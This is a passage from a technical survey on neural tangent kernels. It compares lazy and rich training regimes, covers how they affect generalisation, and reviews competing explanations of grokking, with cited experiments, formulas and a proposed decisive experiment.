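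Under gradient flow with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the NTK still determines exactly how the outputs change, with $f-y$ replaced by the predicted probability minus the label. But the loss reaches zero only if the outputs grow without limit. For two classes, a loss of 0.01 on an example requires an output of about 4.6, and 0.0001 requires 9.2. A network that keeps training must therefore eventually leave the neighbourhood of its starting weights.

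In *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, Yu, Tian and Chen (2025) study fully connected and residual ReLU networks. They prove that at any finite width, some entry of the empirical NTK eventually differs from the infinite-width kernel by at least $\lambda_0/(2n^2)$, where $\lambda_0$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel on the $n$ training inputs. The proof is by contradiction. If the kernel stayed close to its limit, the network would fit every label with increasing confidence and its outputs would go to infinity. The kernel would then have to grow without bound, so it could not have stayed close to its limit.

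In a network with three hidden layers of 2,000 units, trained on six points with alternating labels, the kernel kept changing over 10,000 epochs. On MNIST, kernel values at three chosen points also drifted over 100,000 epochs.

The theorem is of limited use for measuring richness. Its bound shrinks with the square of the number of examples, wide networks stay close to the fixed kernel early in training, and a kernel that grew without changing direction would satisfy the bound. The theorem does establish that the kernel's movement under cross-entropy depends on when training stops. Comparing runs after the same number of epochs can therefore make the faster one look richer. Using the same training loss instead avoids this.

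### A protocol for reporting

1. **Checkpoints.** Save the weights at step 0 and at steps that double from there. Compare runs at equal training loss, with at least three random starts each, and report the spread.
2. **Inputs.** Fix one set of training inputs and one of test inputs, several hundred each, with equal numbers per class. Repeat the measurement with half of them. If the result changes, the sets are too small.
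3. **Kernels.** Compute the full NTK where possible and the feature kernel beside it, and state which is which. Under Adam, also weight the gradients by the current step sizes.
4. **Numbers.** Give the growth factor, the kernel distance from step 0 and the centred label alignment at the start and the end. Add debiased CKA on the test inputs, and repeat the cosines with gradients of equal length.
5. **Chance level.** Shuffle the order of the inputs in one kernel but not the other, and recompute the similarity. A real similarity should lie clearly above this value.
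6. **Weight decay.** Apply the same decay to a copy of the network without any gradient from the data, and measure how far its kernel moves.
7. **Linearised model.** Train it from the same start with the same optimiser, and compare its predictions with the network's on the test inputs throughout training. If they agree, the run was lazy in its predictions, however much the kernel numbers moved. If they disagree while the kernel distance stays small, look first at the growth factor, then at the optimiser.

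## Does a changed kernel mean better features?

A run is rich if the network's features change, whether or not they improve. Many researchers still expect rich training to generalise better, and the early experiments gave them good reason to.

### Tasks where rich training wins

Chizat and colleagues trained VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 with output scales from 1 to $10^7$. Accuracy fell as the scale grew, then levelled off as the network approached its linearised model. They also compared very wide networks, trained normally and in the lazy regime, with linear methods that use fixed features:

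| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| Wide VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Random features | – | 84.2% |
| Hand-designed features | – | 82.3% |
| Wide VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Wide ResNet, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The gap of about 30 percentage points between standard and linearised networks overstates how much fixed features reduce accuracy. The linearised networks did not come close to fitting their training data. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, meaning that some eigenvalues of the kernel are so small that the corresponding patterns take impractically long to learn. The models trained on random features also keep their features fixed, but they trail the standard networks by only 5 to 7 points.

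The advantage is much larger on artificial tasks where the target depends on a few inputs out of many. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, used this function of 30 inputs, each equal to +1 or −1:

$$z_7+z_1+z_2z_7+z_3z_7+z_0z_2z_7+z_0z_4+z_4z_5z_7+z_0z_1z_2z_3z_4z_6z_7 .$$

It is a "staircase" function, because each term adds one new variable to those in the previous term. Once some hidden units respond to $z_7$, gradient descent can find $z_2z_7$ fairly easily, then $z_0z_2z_7$, and so on.

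A fixed kernel can't build on earlier steps in this way. The initial NTK of a very wide fully connected network treats all input variables alike, so every product of seven variables has the same eigenvalue. With 30 variables there are 2,035,800 such products, and kernel regression needs on the order of two million examples to pick out the right one. In the experiments, the network's test error fell orders of magnitude below the kernel's after about 1,000 examples. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, a wide residual network and its NTK performed similarly up to about 10,000 examples.

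Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, trained a two-layer ReLU network to decide whether two vectors of dimension $d$ are the same, a task that people find trivial. The training set contained only $L$ different vectors, and the test used new ones.

In rich training, the hidden units that signal "different" develop weights of the form $(v,-v)$. Such a unit responds to $v\cdot(z_1-z_2)$, which is zero for any identical pair, including pairs of vectors that never appeared in training. With a heuristic argument, Tong and Pehlevan estimate the test accuracy as

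$$\frac12+\frac12\,\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2(L^2-L)}{13(\pi-2)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This gives 97.5% for just five training vectors, whatever the dimension, and simulations agreed well with the formula.

For an infinitely wide lazy network, they proved that the test error is at most of order $e^{-L/d^2}$, so $L$ must grow as $d^2$ for the bound to guarantee a low error. An upper bound can't show that lazy networks need that many vectors, but in simulations they needed many more than rich networks, and more in higher dimensions. Richer networks also needed fewer examples to learn to compare bit patterns or geometric shapes in images.

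### Tasks where lazy training wins

Geiger and colleagues compared the regimes on ordinary image data, using 10,000 training images sorted into two groups. The better regime depended on both the architecture and the data:

| Network | Data | Better regime |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | Lazy |
| Fully connected | Handwritten letters (EMNIST) | Lazy |
| Fully connected | Fashion-MNIST | Lazy |
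| Fully connected | CIFAR-10 | Lazy |
| Fully connected | MNIST, reduced to its 10 main directions of variation | Rich, by a little |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | Rich |
| Convolutional | Fashion-MNIST | Unclear |

The ranking could change with more data, since the two regimes may improve at different rates. Geiger and colleagues cite their related study of a convolutional network on MNIST, in which the test error fell with the number of training examples $n$ as $n^{-1/3}$ in lazy training and $n^{-1/2}$ in rich training. Ten times as much data thus cut the error by 54% in lazy training and 68% in rich training. Rich training was better at every size in that study.

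Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022) argue in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* that learning features can hurt a fully connected network because it favours sparse solutions. This is the same l1 bias that helped in the diagonal model of Woodworth and colleagues. They consider a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs that learns a random function on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions. The lazy solution is a sum of kernel functions centred on the $n$ training points. The rich solution is a sum of at most $n$ ReLUs, however wide the network is.

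Each kernel function averages over a continuum of random units, which makes it smoother than a single ReLU when $d>2$. The lazy predictor is therefore smoother too. Let $\nu$ measure the smoothness of the target, so that its values at two nearby points typically differ by their distance to the power $\nu$. Petrini and colleagues find that the test error falls as $n^{-\beta}$, with

$$\beta_{\text{lazy}}=\frac{\min(2d,\,2\nu)}{d-1},\qquad \beta_{\text{rich}}=\frac{\min(d+2,\,2\nu)}{d-1}.$$

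For rough targets the exponents are equal. For a very smooth target in five dimensions they are 2.5 and 1.75, so ten times as much data divides the error by about 316 in lazy training but only by about 56 in rich training. (The derivation relies on asymptotic arguments, which simulations support, and not on a full proof.)

Image classification also requires a particular kind of smoothness. Stretching or bending a photograph slightly doesn't change what it shows, so a good classifier's output should barely change. Petrini and colleagues found that, on standard image datasets, such deformations changed the outputs of rich fully connected networks more than those of lazy ones. This plausibly explains the rich networks' higher test error, though the evidence is a correlation. They don't extend the explanation to modern convolutional networks, for which they say feature learning is beneficial.

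Rich training can also favour a shortcut. Nam and colleagues encoded the correct label in the first ten pixels of every MNIST training image, and a random label in the same pixels of every test image. They trained all layers of a four-layer fully connected network for the rich case, and only the last layer for the lazy case. The rich network's predictions depended on the encoded labels, and its ten leading features were useless for recognising the digits. The lazy network used the whole image and generalised better.

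In this experiment, the features had improved for the task as defined by the training data. They failed because the shortcut stopped working at test time, and comparing kernels on the training images could not have revealed that.

A small model by George and colleagues helps to explain the preference for shortcuts. The output is linear in the input, and the coefficient of each input direction is half the square of a weight. Let $\mu$ be the total squared size of the inputs along a direction, $c$ the correlation of that direction with the labels (summed over examples), and $\theta_0$ the small starting coefficient. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the times needed to learn the direction are

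$$t_{\text{lazy}}\sim\frac{1}{\mu\,\theta_0},\qquad t_{\text{rich}}\sim\frac1c .$$

The labels don't affect the order in which the lazy model learns the directions. The rich model first learns the direction that correlates best with the labels, and a label written into the input correlates better than any pen stroke.

George and colleagues saw the effect in a ResNet-18 trained to recognise blond hair in 20,000 photographs of celebrities. In this dataset, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a network can use gender as a cue. Early in training, the lazy network did better than the rich one on a test set with equal numbers of blond and non-blond men and women, but the difference later disappeared. On photographs of birds, where the background was the misleading cue, the rich networks ended slightly ahead.

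The same preference helps when some labels are wrong. With 15% of the CIFAR-10 training labels randomised, the rich network spent longer learning the correct labels before it began to memorise the wrong ones, and it reached a lower best test loss than the lazy network.

### An optimum in between

So far the comparison has mostly been between two extremes. Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026), in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, varied the output scale $\alpha$ in small steps and tried several learning rates at each one. They trained VGG-19 and three sizes of ResNet on CIFAR-100, keeping only settings that fitted over 99% of the training data. For ResNet-50, the best test accuracies at four of the scales were:

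| Output scale $\alpha$ | Best test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 4 | 47.1% |
| 1 (default) | 53.6% |
| 1/16 | 59.8% |
| 1/1024 | 54.4% |

Making the default network richer raised its score by 6 points, but going much further erased nearly all of that gain. All four architectures did best at an intermediate richness. In another experiment, Yeom and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on artificial pictures of dogs and controlled how many independent factors varied across the pictures. The default scale scored 1.2 points below the best scale with 32 factors, and 8.9 points below it with 128.

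Yeom and colleagues start their explanation from two-layer ReLU networks with small initial weights, whose hidden units change direction before the loss falls, as in silent alignment. For data from two Gaussian clusters, they bound the test error by a sum of two terms. One term reflects overfitting, which is the problem when training is not rich enough, and the other reflects "over-alignment", in which very small initial weights make the units line up too closely.

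Tong and Pehlevan found a similar limit when they trained networks to classify whether two CIFAR-100 photographs belonged to the same class. Richer training generally helped, but the richest network did worst, and they suspect it overfit.

If test accuracy rises and then falls as richness increases, the correlation between kernel movement and accuracy can be positive, negative or near zero, depending on which settings an experiment includes.

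### Strength and quality of feature learning

Göring and colleagues tackled the inference directly by separating two quantities. The *quality* of the learned features is the gap in test error between kernel regression with the network's NTK and the network itself, when both learn from the same $n$ examples:

$$\Delta(n)=E_{\text{NTK}}(n)-E_{\text{network}}(n).$$

The *strength* of feature learning is the kernel distance from the start of training, $1-\text{CKA}(K_0,K_t)$.

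They then trained networks on true labels and on shuffled ones. A network can memorise shuffled labels but can't learn anything from them that helps on new inputs. If strength indicated quality, it should be clearly higher with true labels.

In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the NTK turned about as far with shuffled labels as with true ones, so a large kernel distance does not predict a low test error. The result is less informative about $\Delta$, the performance gap between the network and the kernel. With shuffled labels, both perform at chance, so $\Delta$ is about zero. With true labels, $\Delta$ was also small up to about 10,000 examples in an earlier comparison by the same researchers. At most of the training-set sizes they tried, even a perfect measure of $\Delta$ would therefore have shown little difference between true and shuffled labels.

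The staircase function is a better test because the gap there is very large. At first the result favoured kernel movement, because with about 3,000 examples or more, strength was higher with true labels than with shuffled ones. But when Göring and colleagues set $\alpha=100$, which should make training lazier, the difference in strength disappeared.

The paper gives two conflicting descriptions of the test error. According to the main text, the learning curves for true and shuffled labels also became indistinguishable. That would mean the rescaled network no longer generalised, so strength and quality would have disappeared together, as the lazy theory predicts. According to the figure's caption and the next sentence of the text, rescaling hardly affected the test error. Only this second description supports the claim that strength and generalisation are decoupled. The staircase result is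 therefore weak evidence until someone repeats it, ideally also reporting the linearised model's error.

Göring and colleagues also tried two kinds of measure that don't use the NTK. The first counts how many leading eigenfunctions of the feature kernel are needed to express 95% of the network's output. It did not distinguish true labels from shuffled ones on either task, which is consistent with the earlier shuffled-label result for $D_{LR}$. The second measures how much individual features or inputs have their own dimension in a hidden layer. With 20,000 staircase examples, the first layer's capacity went to a few features when the labels were true but not when they were shuffled. This pattern faded in deeper layers, and the distribution depended heavily on the output scale.

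The feature-kernel measure closely followed the test error as the training set grew when it counted the eigenfunctions needed to express the *true target* instead of the network's output. The relevant difference was between comparing the network with the right answer and describing what it computes, rather than between the NTK and the feature kernel.

### What each alignment can predict

**Alignment with the initial kernel** predicts test error only when it stays close to 1 and the kernel hardly grows. The network then performs like kernel regression with its initial NTK, whose error can be computed without training the network. A fall in alignment doesn't show whether the network will do better or worse than that kernel regression. It should do far better on staircase functions, but a fully connected network will probably do somewhat worse on images.

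How well that kernel regression generalises depends on the **alignment between the initial kernel and the target**. Kernel theory predicts that the error falls quickly with more data if most of the target lies along eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues. Göring and colleagues plotted the share of the target that the leading eigenfunctions capture, and this curve correctly predicted that the NTK would succeed on CIFAR-10 and fail on the staircase function. The full curve is more informative than a single cosine, which mostly reflects the few largest eigenvalues. Rich training also has less to gain when the initial alignment is high.

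**A rise in alignment with the training labels** is weak evidence of better generalisation. In Shan and Bordelon's model, the kernel aligns with the training labels even if they are random. The rise does predict faster fitting of the training set, and it can help predict test error among networks trained on the same correctly labelled data. However, Canatar and Pehlevan found that the last layer's alignment on training images predicted accuracy much less well than its alignment on test images.

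**Alignment with the labels of held-out inputs** is the best guide of the four, because memorised labels can't raise it except by chance. But anyone who has those labels can also measure the test error, so the alignment is mainly useful for explaining an improvement, for instance by finding the layer or stage of training where it arose. The measure is also reliable only if the held-out inputs resemble the inputs the network will later be used on. If Nam and colleagues had held out some of their training images, with the correct labels still written in the corner, the rich network's features would have scored highly.

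## Is grokking a switch from lazy to rich training?

Some tasks can't be learned with a network's initial kernel, at least from the data available. If a network starts in the lazy regime on such a task, it should fit the training data first and generalise only after leaving that regime. Kumar and colleagues propose this as the cause of grokking, the delayed generalisation that Power and colleagues reported in 2022. The standard example is modular addition. A network is trained on some of the pairs $(a,b)$ to output the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by a prime $p$. It soon answers every training pair correctly but fails on nearly all the others, which it learns to answer only thousands of steps later.

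### A quadratic target

The main example of Kumar and colleagues is simple enough to follow by hand. The network has $m$ hidden units, and all its readout weights are fixed at 1:

$$f(x)=\frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\phi(w_i\cdot x),\qquad \phi(h)=h+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}h^2,\qquad y(x)=\tfrac12(\beta\cdot x)^2 .$$

The inputs have $d$ independent Gaussian coordinates with variance $1/d$. Let $\bar w$ be the average of the weight vectors $w_i$, and $M$ the average of the matrices $w_iw_i^\top$. Up to a constant factor, the NTK is

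$$K(x,x')=x\cdot x'\,\big[1+\varepsilon\,\bar w\cdot(x+x')+\varepsilon^2\,x^\top Mx'\big].$$

In a wide network, $\bar w$ starts at zero and $M$ at the identity, so the initial kernel is $x\cdot x'+\varepsilon^2(x\cdot x')^2$. Its eigenvalues are $1/d$ for linear functions and $2\varepsilon^2/d^2$ for nearly all quadratic ones. (The paper's main text has $2\varepsilon/d^2$, but its appendix derives $2\varepsilon^2/d^2$.) With $d=100$ and $\varepsilon=1$, these are 0.01 and 0.0002. At the start of training, the network therefore learns linear functions 50 times as fast as quadratic ones, although the target has no linear part.

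The initial kernel also has no preference for the right quadratic function. In 100 dimensions there are 5,050 independent ones, and kernel regression needs on the order of $d^2$ examples to tell them apart. A network that learns features only has to find the direction $\beta$, which has 100 coordinates, so a number of examples proportional to $d$ can be enough. As it finds this direction, $M$ turns towards $\beta\beta^\top$, and the last term of the kernel turns towards a multiple of

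$$(x\cdot x')(\beta\cdot x)(\beta\cdot x')=\sum_{j=1}^{d}x_j(\beta\cdot x)\;x'_j(\beta\cdot x').$$

This term covers only $d$ quadratic functions, the products of $\beta\cdot x$ with each coordinate, and the target is a combination of them.

The test error splits into three parts:

$$\frac14\left(\frac{\lVert\beta\rVert^2-\alpha\varepsilon\operatorname{tr}M}{d}\right)^2+\frac{1}{2d^2}\lVert\alpha\varepsilon M-\beta\beta^\top\rVert_F^2+\frac{\alpha^2}{d}\lVert\bar w\rVert^2 .$$

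The first part is large when the weights have the wrong overall size, the second when they point in the wrong directions, and the third when the network has learned a linear function. In a run of plain gradient descent without weight decay, the third part grew first. The network was fitting its training data with linear functions, which made its test predictions worse. After 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, the weights began to align with $\beta$ and the third part shrank, so the test loss fell.

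From this example, Kumar and colleagues derive three conditions for grokking:

1. The top eigenvectors of the initial NTK are poorly aligned with the labels.
2. The training set is large enough for a network that learns features to generalise, but small enough that training and test loss can separate.
3. Training starts in the lazy regime.

### Changing the three conditions

They tested these conditions by changing one or two things at a time:

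| Setting | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic target | 50 training examples | No generalisation |
| Quadratic target | 120 training examples | Grokking |
| Quadratic target | 500 training examples | Training and test loss fall together |
| Gaussian inputs | Labels replaced by the 1st eigenvector of the initial NTK | Immediate generalisation |
| Gaussian inputs | Labels replaced by the 70th eigenvector | Grokking |
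| Gaussian inputs | Labels replaced by the 100th eigenvector | No generalisation |
| MNIST, large initial weights | $\alpha$ reduced to 0.0001 | Grokking disappears |
| One-layer transformer, modular addition | $\alpha$ reduced to 0.15 | Grokking almost disappears |

The eigenvector experiment is the cleanest test of the first condition because it makes the task harder for the initial kernel without changing the network or the inputs. For a given eigenvector, more training data could turn a failure to generalize into grokking, and still more data removed the delay in generalization.

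On the quadratic target, a larger $\alpha$ lengthened the delay and raised the final test loss, even though Kumar and colleagues kept the initial speed of learning the same. Larger initial weights had the same effect.

Poor initial alignment also lengthened the delay, but it led to a lower final test loss. Near the lazy limit, the squared distance that the parameters must move is about $y^\top K_0^{-1}y$, which is large when the labels lie along eigenvectors of $K_0$ with small eigenvalues. With such labels, the parameters have to move so far that the network's linearisation fails, and the network learns better features.

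The delay before grokking depends on the balance between layers as well as the output scale. Kunin and colleagues found that an upstream initialization, in which the earlier layers learn faster, shortened the time to grokking in modular arithmetic. This fits the lazy-to-rich account, since upstream initializations make nonlinear networks richer.

The transformer is the weakest evidence for the account. It trains with AdamW (Adam with weight decay) and cross-entropy, and Kumar and colleagues found that its loss departs early from the linearised model's, yet it still groks. They conclude that the lazy-to-rich transition is sufficient for delayed feature learning but not necessary. The experiment shows that $\alpha$ controls the transformer's delay, but not that the transformer was lazy until it generalised.

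### Weight norm and weight decay

Earlier explanations focused on the size of the weights. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on several tasks by enlarging the initial weights. They argued that solutions that generalise have smaller weights, and that weight decay takes a long time to reach them. Varma and colleagues (2023) argued that a generalising circuit replaces a memorising one because it achieves the same loss with smaller weights.

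Kumar and colleagues show that grokking doesn't require the weight norm to fall. In two examples, the quadratic target and a two-layer network that learns addition modulo 23, the norm *rises* while the network groks. Both use plain gradient descent without weight decay. The modular addition network has 100 hidden units and trains on 90% of the pairs. They argue that large initial weights delay generalization by making the network lazy.

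These examples don't rule out weight decay as a cause of grokking elsewhere. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) still treats it as the main cause of delayed generalisation in modular addition. In the transformer, Kumar and colleagues found that raising the weight decay from 1 to 5 at $\alpha=0.5$ removed the delay, and raising $\alpha$ to 1.4 then brought it back. They suggest that weight decay pushes networks out of the lazy regime. It isn't obvious how it would do this, because uniform shrinking, as described earlier, doesn't change the direction of a homogeneous network's kernel.

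Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, supply the missing step. They study smooth homogeneous networks with large initial weights of scale $s$, weak weight decay $\mu$ and an initial output of zero. During the early phase, the weights shrink but keep almost the same direction:

$$w(t)\approx s\,e^{-\mu t}\,\bar w_0,$$

where $\bar w_0$ is the starting point before scaling. If multiplying the weights by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^q$, this shrinking network acts like one with an output scale of $(s\,e^{-\mu t})^q$. It is lazy while this factor is large, and the factor falls to 1 at

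$$t^*=\frac{1}{\mu}\log s .$$

Lyu and colleagues proved that the transition happens around $t^*$. For any small $c$, the network still computes the initial kernel's solution at time $(1-c)\,t^*$. By $(1+c)\,t^*$, it has come close to satisfying the first-order conditions for the smallest weights that fit the data (or, in classification, for the largest margin). The result holds in the limit of large $s$, with $\mu$ falling as a power of $s$. The transition is short compared with the wait before it, but it may still take many steps.

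In one of their examples, the network is trained on 5% of the entries in a 97-by-97 multiplication table. The kernel solution sets nearly all the missing entries to zero, but the solution with the smallest weights can recover the table, because a multiplication table has rank 1. With $s=10$, a weight decay of $10^{-4}$ and a learning rate of 0.1, the formula predicts the transition at about 230,000 steps. In the experiment, the training loss reached its minimum after about 10 steps and the test loss fell after about a million. This is about four times the predicted number, but the formula is only a limiting result.

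Another example is a classification version of Woodworth and colleagues' diagonal model, whose solution favours a small l2 norm early in training and a small l1 norm later. With 256 examples and 100,000 input coordinates, only three of which matter, the network fitted the training data quickly and later jumped to 100% test accuracy.

Lyu and colleagues then chose data that suited the l2 solution instead, using 32 examples from two classes separated by a wide gap along a random direction. Test accuracy reached 100% early and later dropped to nearly 50%, which they call "misgrokking". The network again went from lazy to rich, but this time it lost its ability to generalise. The transition can explain when test performance changes, but whether it improves depends on how well each of the two solutions suits the task.

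### Delays with fixed features

Weight decay can also delay generalisation in a model whose kernel never changes. Take a linear model with more parameters than training examples, and split its parameters into a part $w_\parallel$ that lies along the training inputs' feature vectors and a part $w_\perp$ perpendicular to all of them. The perpendicular part has no effect on the training outputs, so only weight decay acts on it:

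$$w_\perp(t)=e^{-\mu t}\,w_\perp(0).$$

It does add noise to the outputs on new inputs. If it starts with size $s$, it takes time $(1/\mu)\log s$ to shrink to size 1, which is the waiting time in the theorem of Lyu and colleagues. The model can fit its training data long before then.

As Pracher and colleagues point out, Xu, Vardi and Safran proved in 2026 that ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay, can grok from start to finish. A delay that shrinks in proportion to the learning rate times the weight decay is therefore not evidence of a lazy-to-rich transition. Experiments that start the output at zero are more informative because they remove this source of noise.

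Pracher and colleagues also explain how weight decay can make the kernel itself improve after the training data are fitted. The error that weight decay leaves unfitted keeps acting on the kernel. For a two-layer ReLU network without biases, let $\Lambda$ be the strength of the kernel along one direction of the task, and $y$ the size of the target along it. Once the fast fitting is over, $\Lambda$ approximately follows

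$$\frac{d\Lambda}{dt}=2\mu\left(\frac{a\,y}{\Lambda+2\mu}-\Lambda\right),$$

where $a$ measures how strongly the remaining error reinforces the kernel. The kernel grows along this direction until it reaches

$$\Lambda_*=-\mu+\sqrt{\mu^2+a\,y}.$$

Stronger weight decay speeds up the process but lowers the ceiling. If the ceiling is too low for the network to get the test examples right, the network never generalises. The derivation assumes that $a$ is positive and roughly constant, and that different directions of the task hardly affect one another.

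In one experiment, 7,560 two-layer networks were trained on addition modulo 23, each with a different combination of learning rate and weight decay. The time at which test accuracy first rose was inversely proportional to the product of the two settings, as predicted, and 1,890 one-block transformers behaved similarly. Fixed features can produce the same scaling, so the kernel measurements are better evidence of whether training switched from lazy to rich. In a network learning addition modulo 97, the leading eigenvectors of the NTK, averaged by label, became regular waves across the 97 possible answers. This structure strengthened between steps 3,000 and 20,000, and training accuracy was already saturated for much of that time.

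### When the kernel and the features change

Other measurements also show the kernel aligning with the task. *Feature Learning Dynamics under Grokking in a Sparse Parity Task* (Sanguino Baustiste, Bachmann and colleagues) studied networks that have to find the few input bits that determine a label. While the networks overfitted, the NTK's eigenfunctions gave spurious features, but the top ones later aligned with the predictive bits. According to Pracher and colleagues, *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) shows a similar change in modular arithmetic, where the leading eigenvectors align with the waves the network uses to compute its answer.

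In *Delays in generalization match delayed changes in representational geometry*, Zheng, Daruwalla and colleagues (2024) report that on image classification tasks, the NTK moved well away from its initial state before test performance improved. This is evidence against the kernel staying fixed until grokking. Grokking coincided instead with a rapid rise in manifold capacity, which measures how easily a linear classifier can separate whole classes.

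This contradicts the claim that a network stays lazy until it groks. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the kernel aligns with the labels late in training, because the distance from the initial kernel doesn't show which direction the kernel moved.

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou and colleagues looked at the features instead. They trained fully connected networks and transformers on modular addition, the composition of permutations and sparse parity, and tracked the critical dimension, which falls as classes become easier to separate. It fell throughout training, whereas it should have stayed flat until grokking if feature learning had begun only then. About 20% to 80% of the total fall on training inputs, and 5% to 50% on test inputs, came before test accuracy began to rise.

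The range for test inputs is wide enough to affect the interpretation. At 50%, the flat accuracy curve hid half the improvement, but at 5% the result is close to the lazy-to-rich account. Both figures include the initial period when the network was still fitting its training data.

Chou and colleagues attribute the delay to the readout adapting quickly to the training examples while the features improve slowly. As evidence, they compare how well the feature kernel aligns with the labels on training and test inputs. The gap between the two alignments was typically largest after the network fit the training data and before grokking began, then shrank. It was much smaller in runs that did not grok.

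In Chou and colleagues' experiments, alignment sometimes rose and fell during training, whereas Kumar and colleagues had seen it rise steadily in the quadratic example. But the two groups measured different parts of the NTK. The readout weights in the quadratic example are fixed, so only the hidden layer's weights contribute to its NTK, while Chou and colleagues used only the last-layer NTK, or feature kernel. The tasks also differ, as do most of the optimisers, since Chou and colleagues trained all but one of these task and architecture combinations with AdamW. Because of these differences, neither result can refute the other.

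### The disputed MNIST example

The disagreement over MNIST is more direct. Kumar and colleagues count it as grokking that disappears when they make the network less lazy. Chou and colleagues call it spurious. They used only 1,000 training images and multiplied the initial weights by 6. Before test accuracy rose, the features got worse: the critical dimension increased, and a new linear classifier fitted to the features became less accurate. The network's own readout also overfitted much more than the new classifier did. They conclude that the apparent delay came from a poorly fitted readout applied to deteriorating features.

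The deterioration is hard to reconcile with fixed features. To remove grokking in their control experiment, Chou and colleagues returned the initial weights to their normal size and used 10,000 images. The lazy-to-rich account also predicts that smaller initial weights or more data should remove the delay, so this result doesn't favour either explanation. Chou and colleagues add that the network reaches only about 80% test accuracy, compared with nearly 98% for a support vector machine. But 98% is typical of a support vector machine trained on all 60,000 images, so it is probably too high a standard for a model trained on 1,000.

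The choice of performance measure can create apparent grokking. Kumar and colleagues examined a student network that imitates a teacher, counting the student's output as correct when it is within a chosen distance of the teacher's. Accuracy showed a dramatic delayed jump for some choices of this distance but not for others, although the training run was the same. The training and test losses fell together throughout.

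Classification accuracy can jump for a related reason. A test example becomes correct when the output for the right class exceeds the outputs for all the others. Pracher and colleagues explain that if many examples reach that point at similar kernel strengths, a smooth improvement in the features produces a sudden rise in accuracy. The gradual improvement that Chou and colleagues found is therefore compatible with feature learning as the cause of grokking. It conflicts only with the idea that feature learning starts when test accuracy begins to rise.

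### An experiment that would decide

Much of the disagreement is about how widely the lazy-to-rich account applies. The quadratic example shows that a lazy start can cause grokking. The newer experiments on algorithmic tasks mostly used the default output scale and strong weight decay, so they may not have met the third condition, a lazy start. They show that networks can grok without staying lazy, which Kumar and colleagues had already accepted for the transformer. Researchers still don't know whether feature learning in a standard grokking run starts late, proceeds slowly from the beginning, or doesn't cause the delay.

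*How to Tame Grokking* (2026) reports that directly changing the geometry of hidden representations made networks grok up to 52 times sooner, while stronger interventions delayed or prevented generalisation. The effective dimension of the representations also consistently changed before test performance improved. This is good evidence that representations influence the delay in generalisation, but it doesn't show whether the representations were improving during an ordinary plateau.

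A better test would use the same modular addition task, network and initial weights throughout, with an initial output of zero, and combine three measurements:

1. Train the linearised model from step 0 with the same optimiser and weight decay as the network.
2. At checkpoints on the plateau, compute the full NTK and use it for kernel regression on the training pairs. Test the result on the remaining pairs.
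3. Just before test accuracy rises, return the lower layers to the directions their weights had when the network first fitted the training data, but keep their current norms. Refit the readout briefly and continue training.

The third step would undo any feature learning on the plateau without undoing the effect of weight decay on the size of the weights. The three explanations predict different results:

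| Measurement | Feature learning starts late | Feature learning is slow throughout | Features are fixed and weight decay causes the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearised model | Matches the network until shortly before grokking, then fails to generalise | Departs from the network early | Groks at the same time as the network |
| Regression with the current NTK | Poor until shortly before grokking | Improves steadily on the plateau | Good from the start |
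| Returning the lower layers to their earlier directions | Hardly delays grokking | Delays grokking by much of the plateau's length | Hardly delays grokking |

The experiment should use both plain gradient descent and AdamW, at several values of $\alpha$. The factor $\alpha$ should multiply the output itself. In one appendix, Chou and colleagues describe their scale as a factor on the readout's initial weights, which would also change the balance between layers. They call large values rich in that appendix and lazy in a later one. If the lazy-to-rich account is right about the cause but too general, the results should match the first column at large $\alpha$ and move towards the second as $\alpha$ falls.

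## Are large networks and fine-tuned language models lazy or rich?

The grokking experiments trained small networks from random weights. Large language models are usually pretrained from random weights to predict huge amounts of text, then fine-tuned from the pretrained weights for a narrower task. Pretraining is very probably rich. Fine-tuning is often close to lazy, but only if one measures change from the pretrained weights.

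### Pretraining

If practical networks were lazy, they would improve with more data at the same rate as their initial kernels. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran tested this in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*. They trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, a large set of generated images that resemble CIFAR-10. They fitted the same data with the network's initial NTK and with the NTK of an infinitely wide version. In each case, the test error fell as a power of the number of training images:

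| Learner | Exponent | Fall in error with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.307 | 51% |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 39% |
| Network's initial NTK | 0.185 | 35% |

The kernels therefore fall further behind as the dataset grows. The network's exponent stayed between 0.26 and 0.33 when the researchers changed the width or the optimiser settings, or made moderate changes to the learning rate.

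This network used the NTK scaling, so enough width would have made it lazy. With 4,000 training images, widening it first lowered the test error and then raised it towards that of the infinite-width kernel. But a network is equivalent to a kernel when its width is much larger than the number of training examples, and in practice the width is usually much smaller. The network was also lazy at the start of training, performing much like its initial kernel for about 140 batches, or half an epoch, before their performance diverged.

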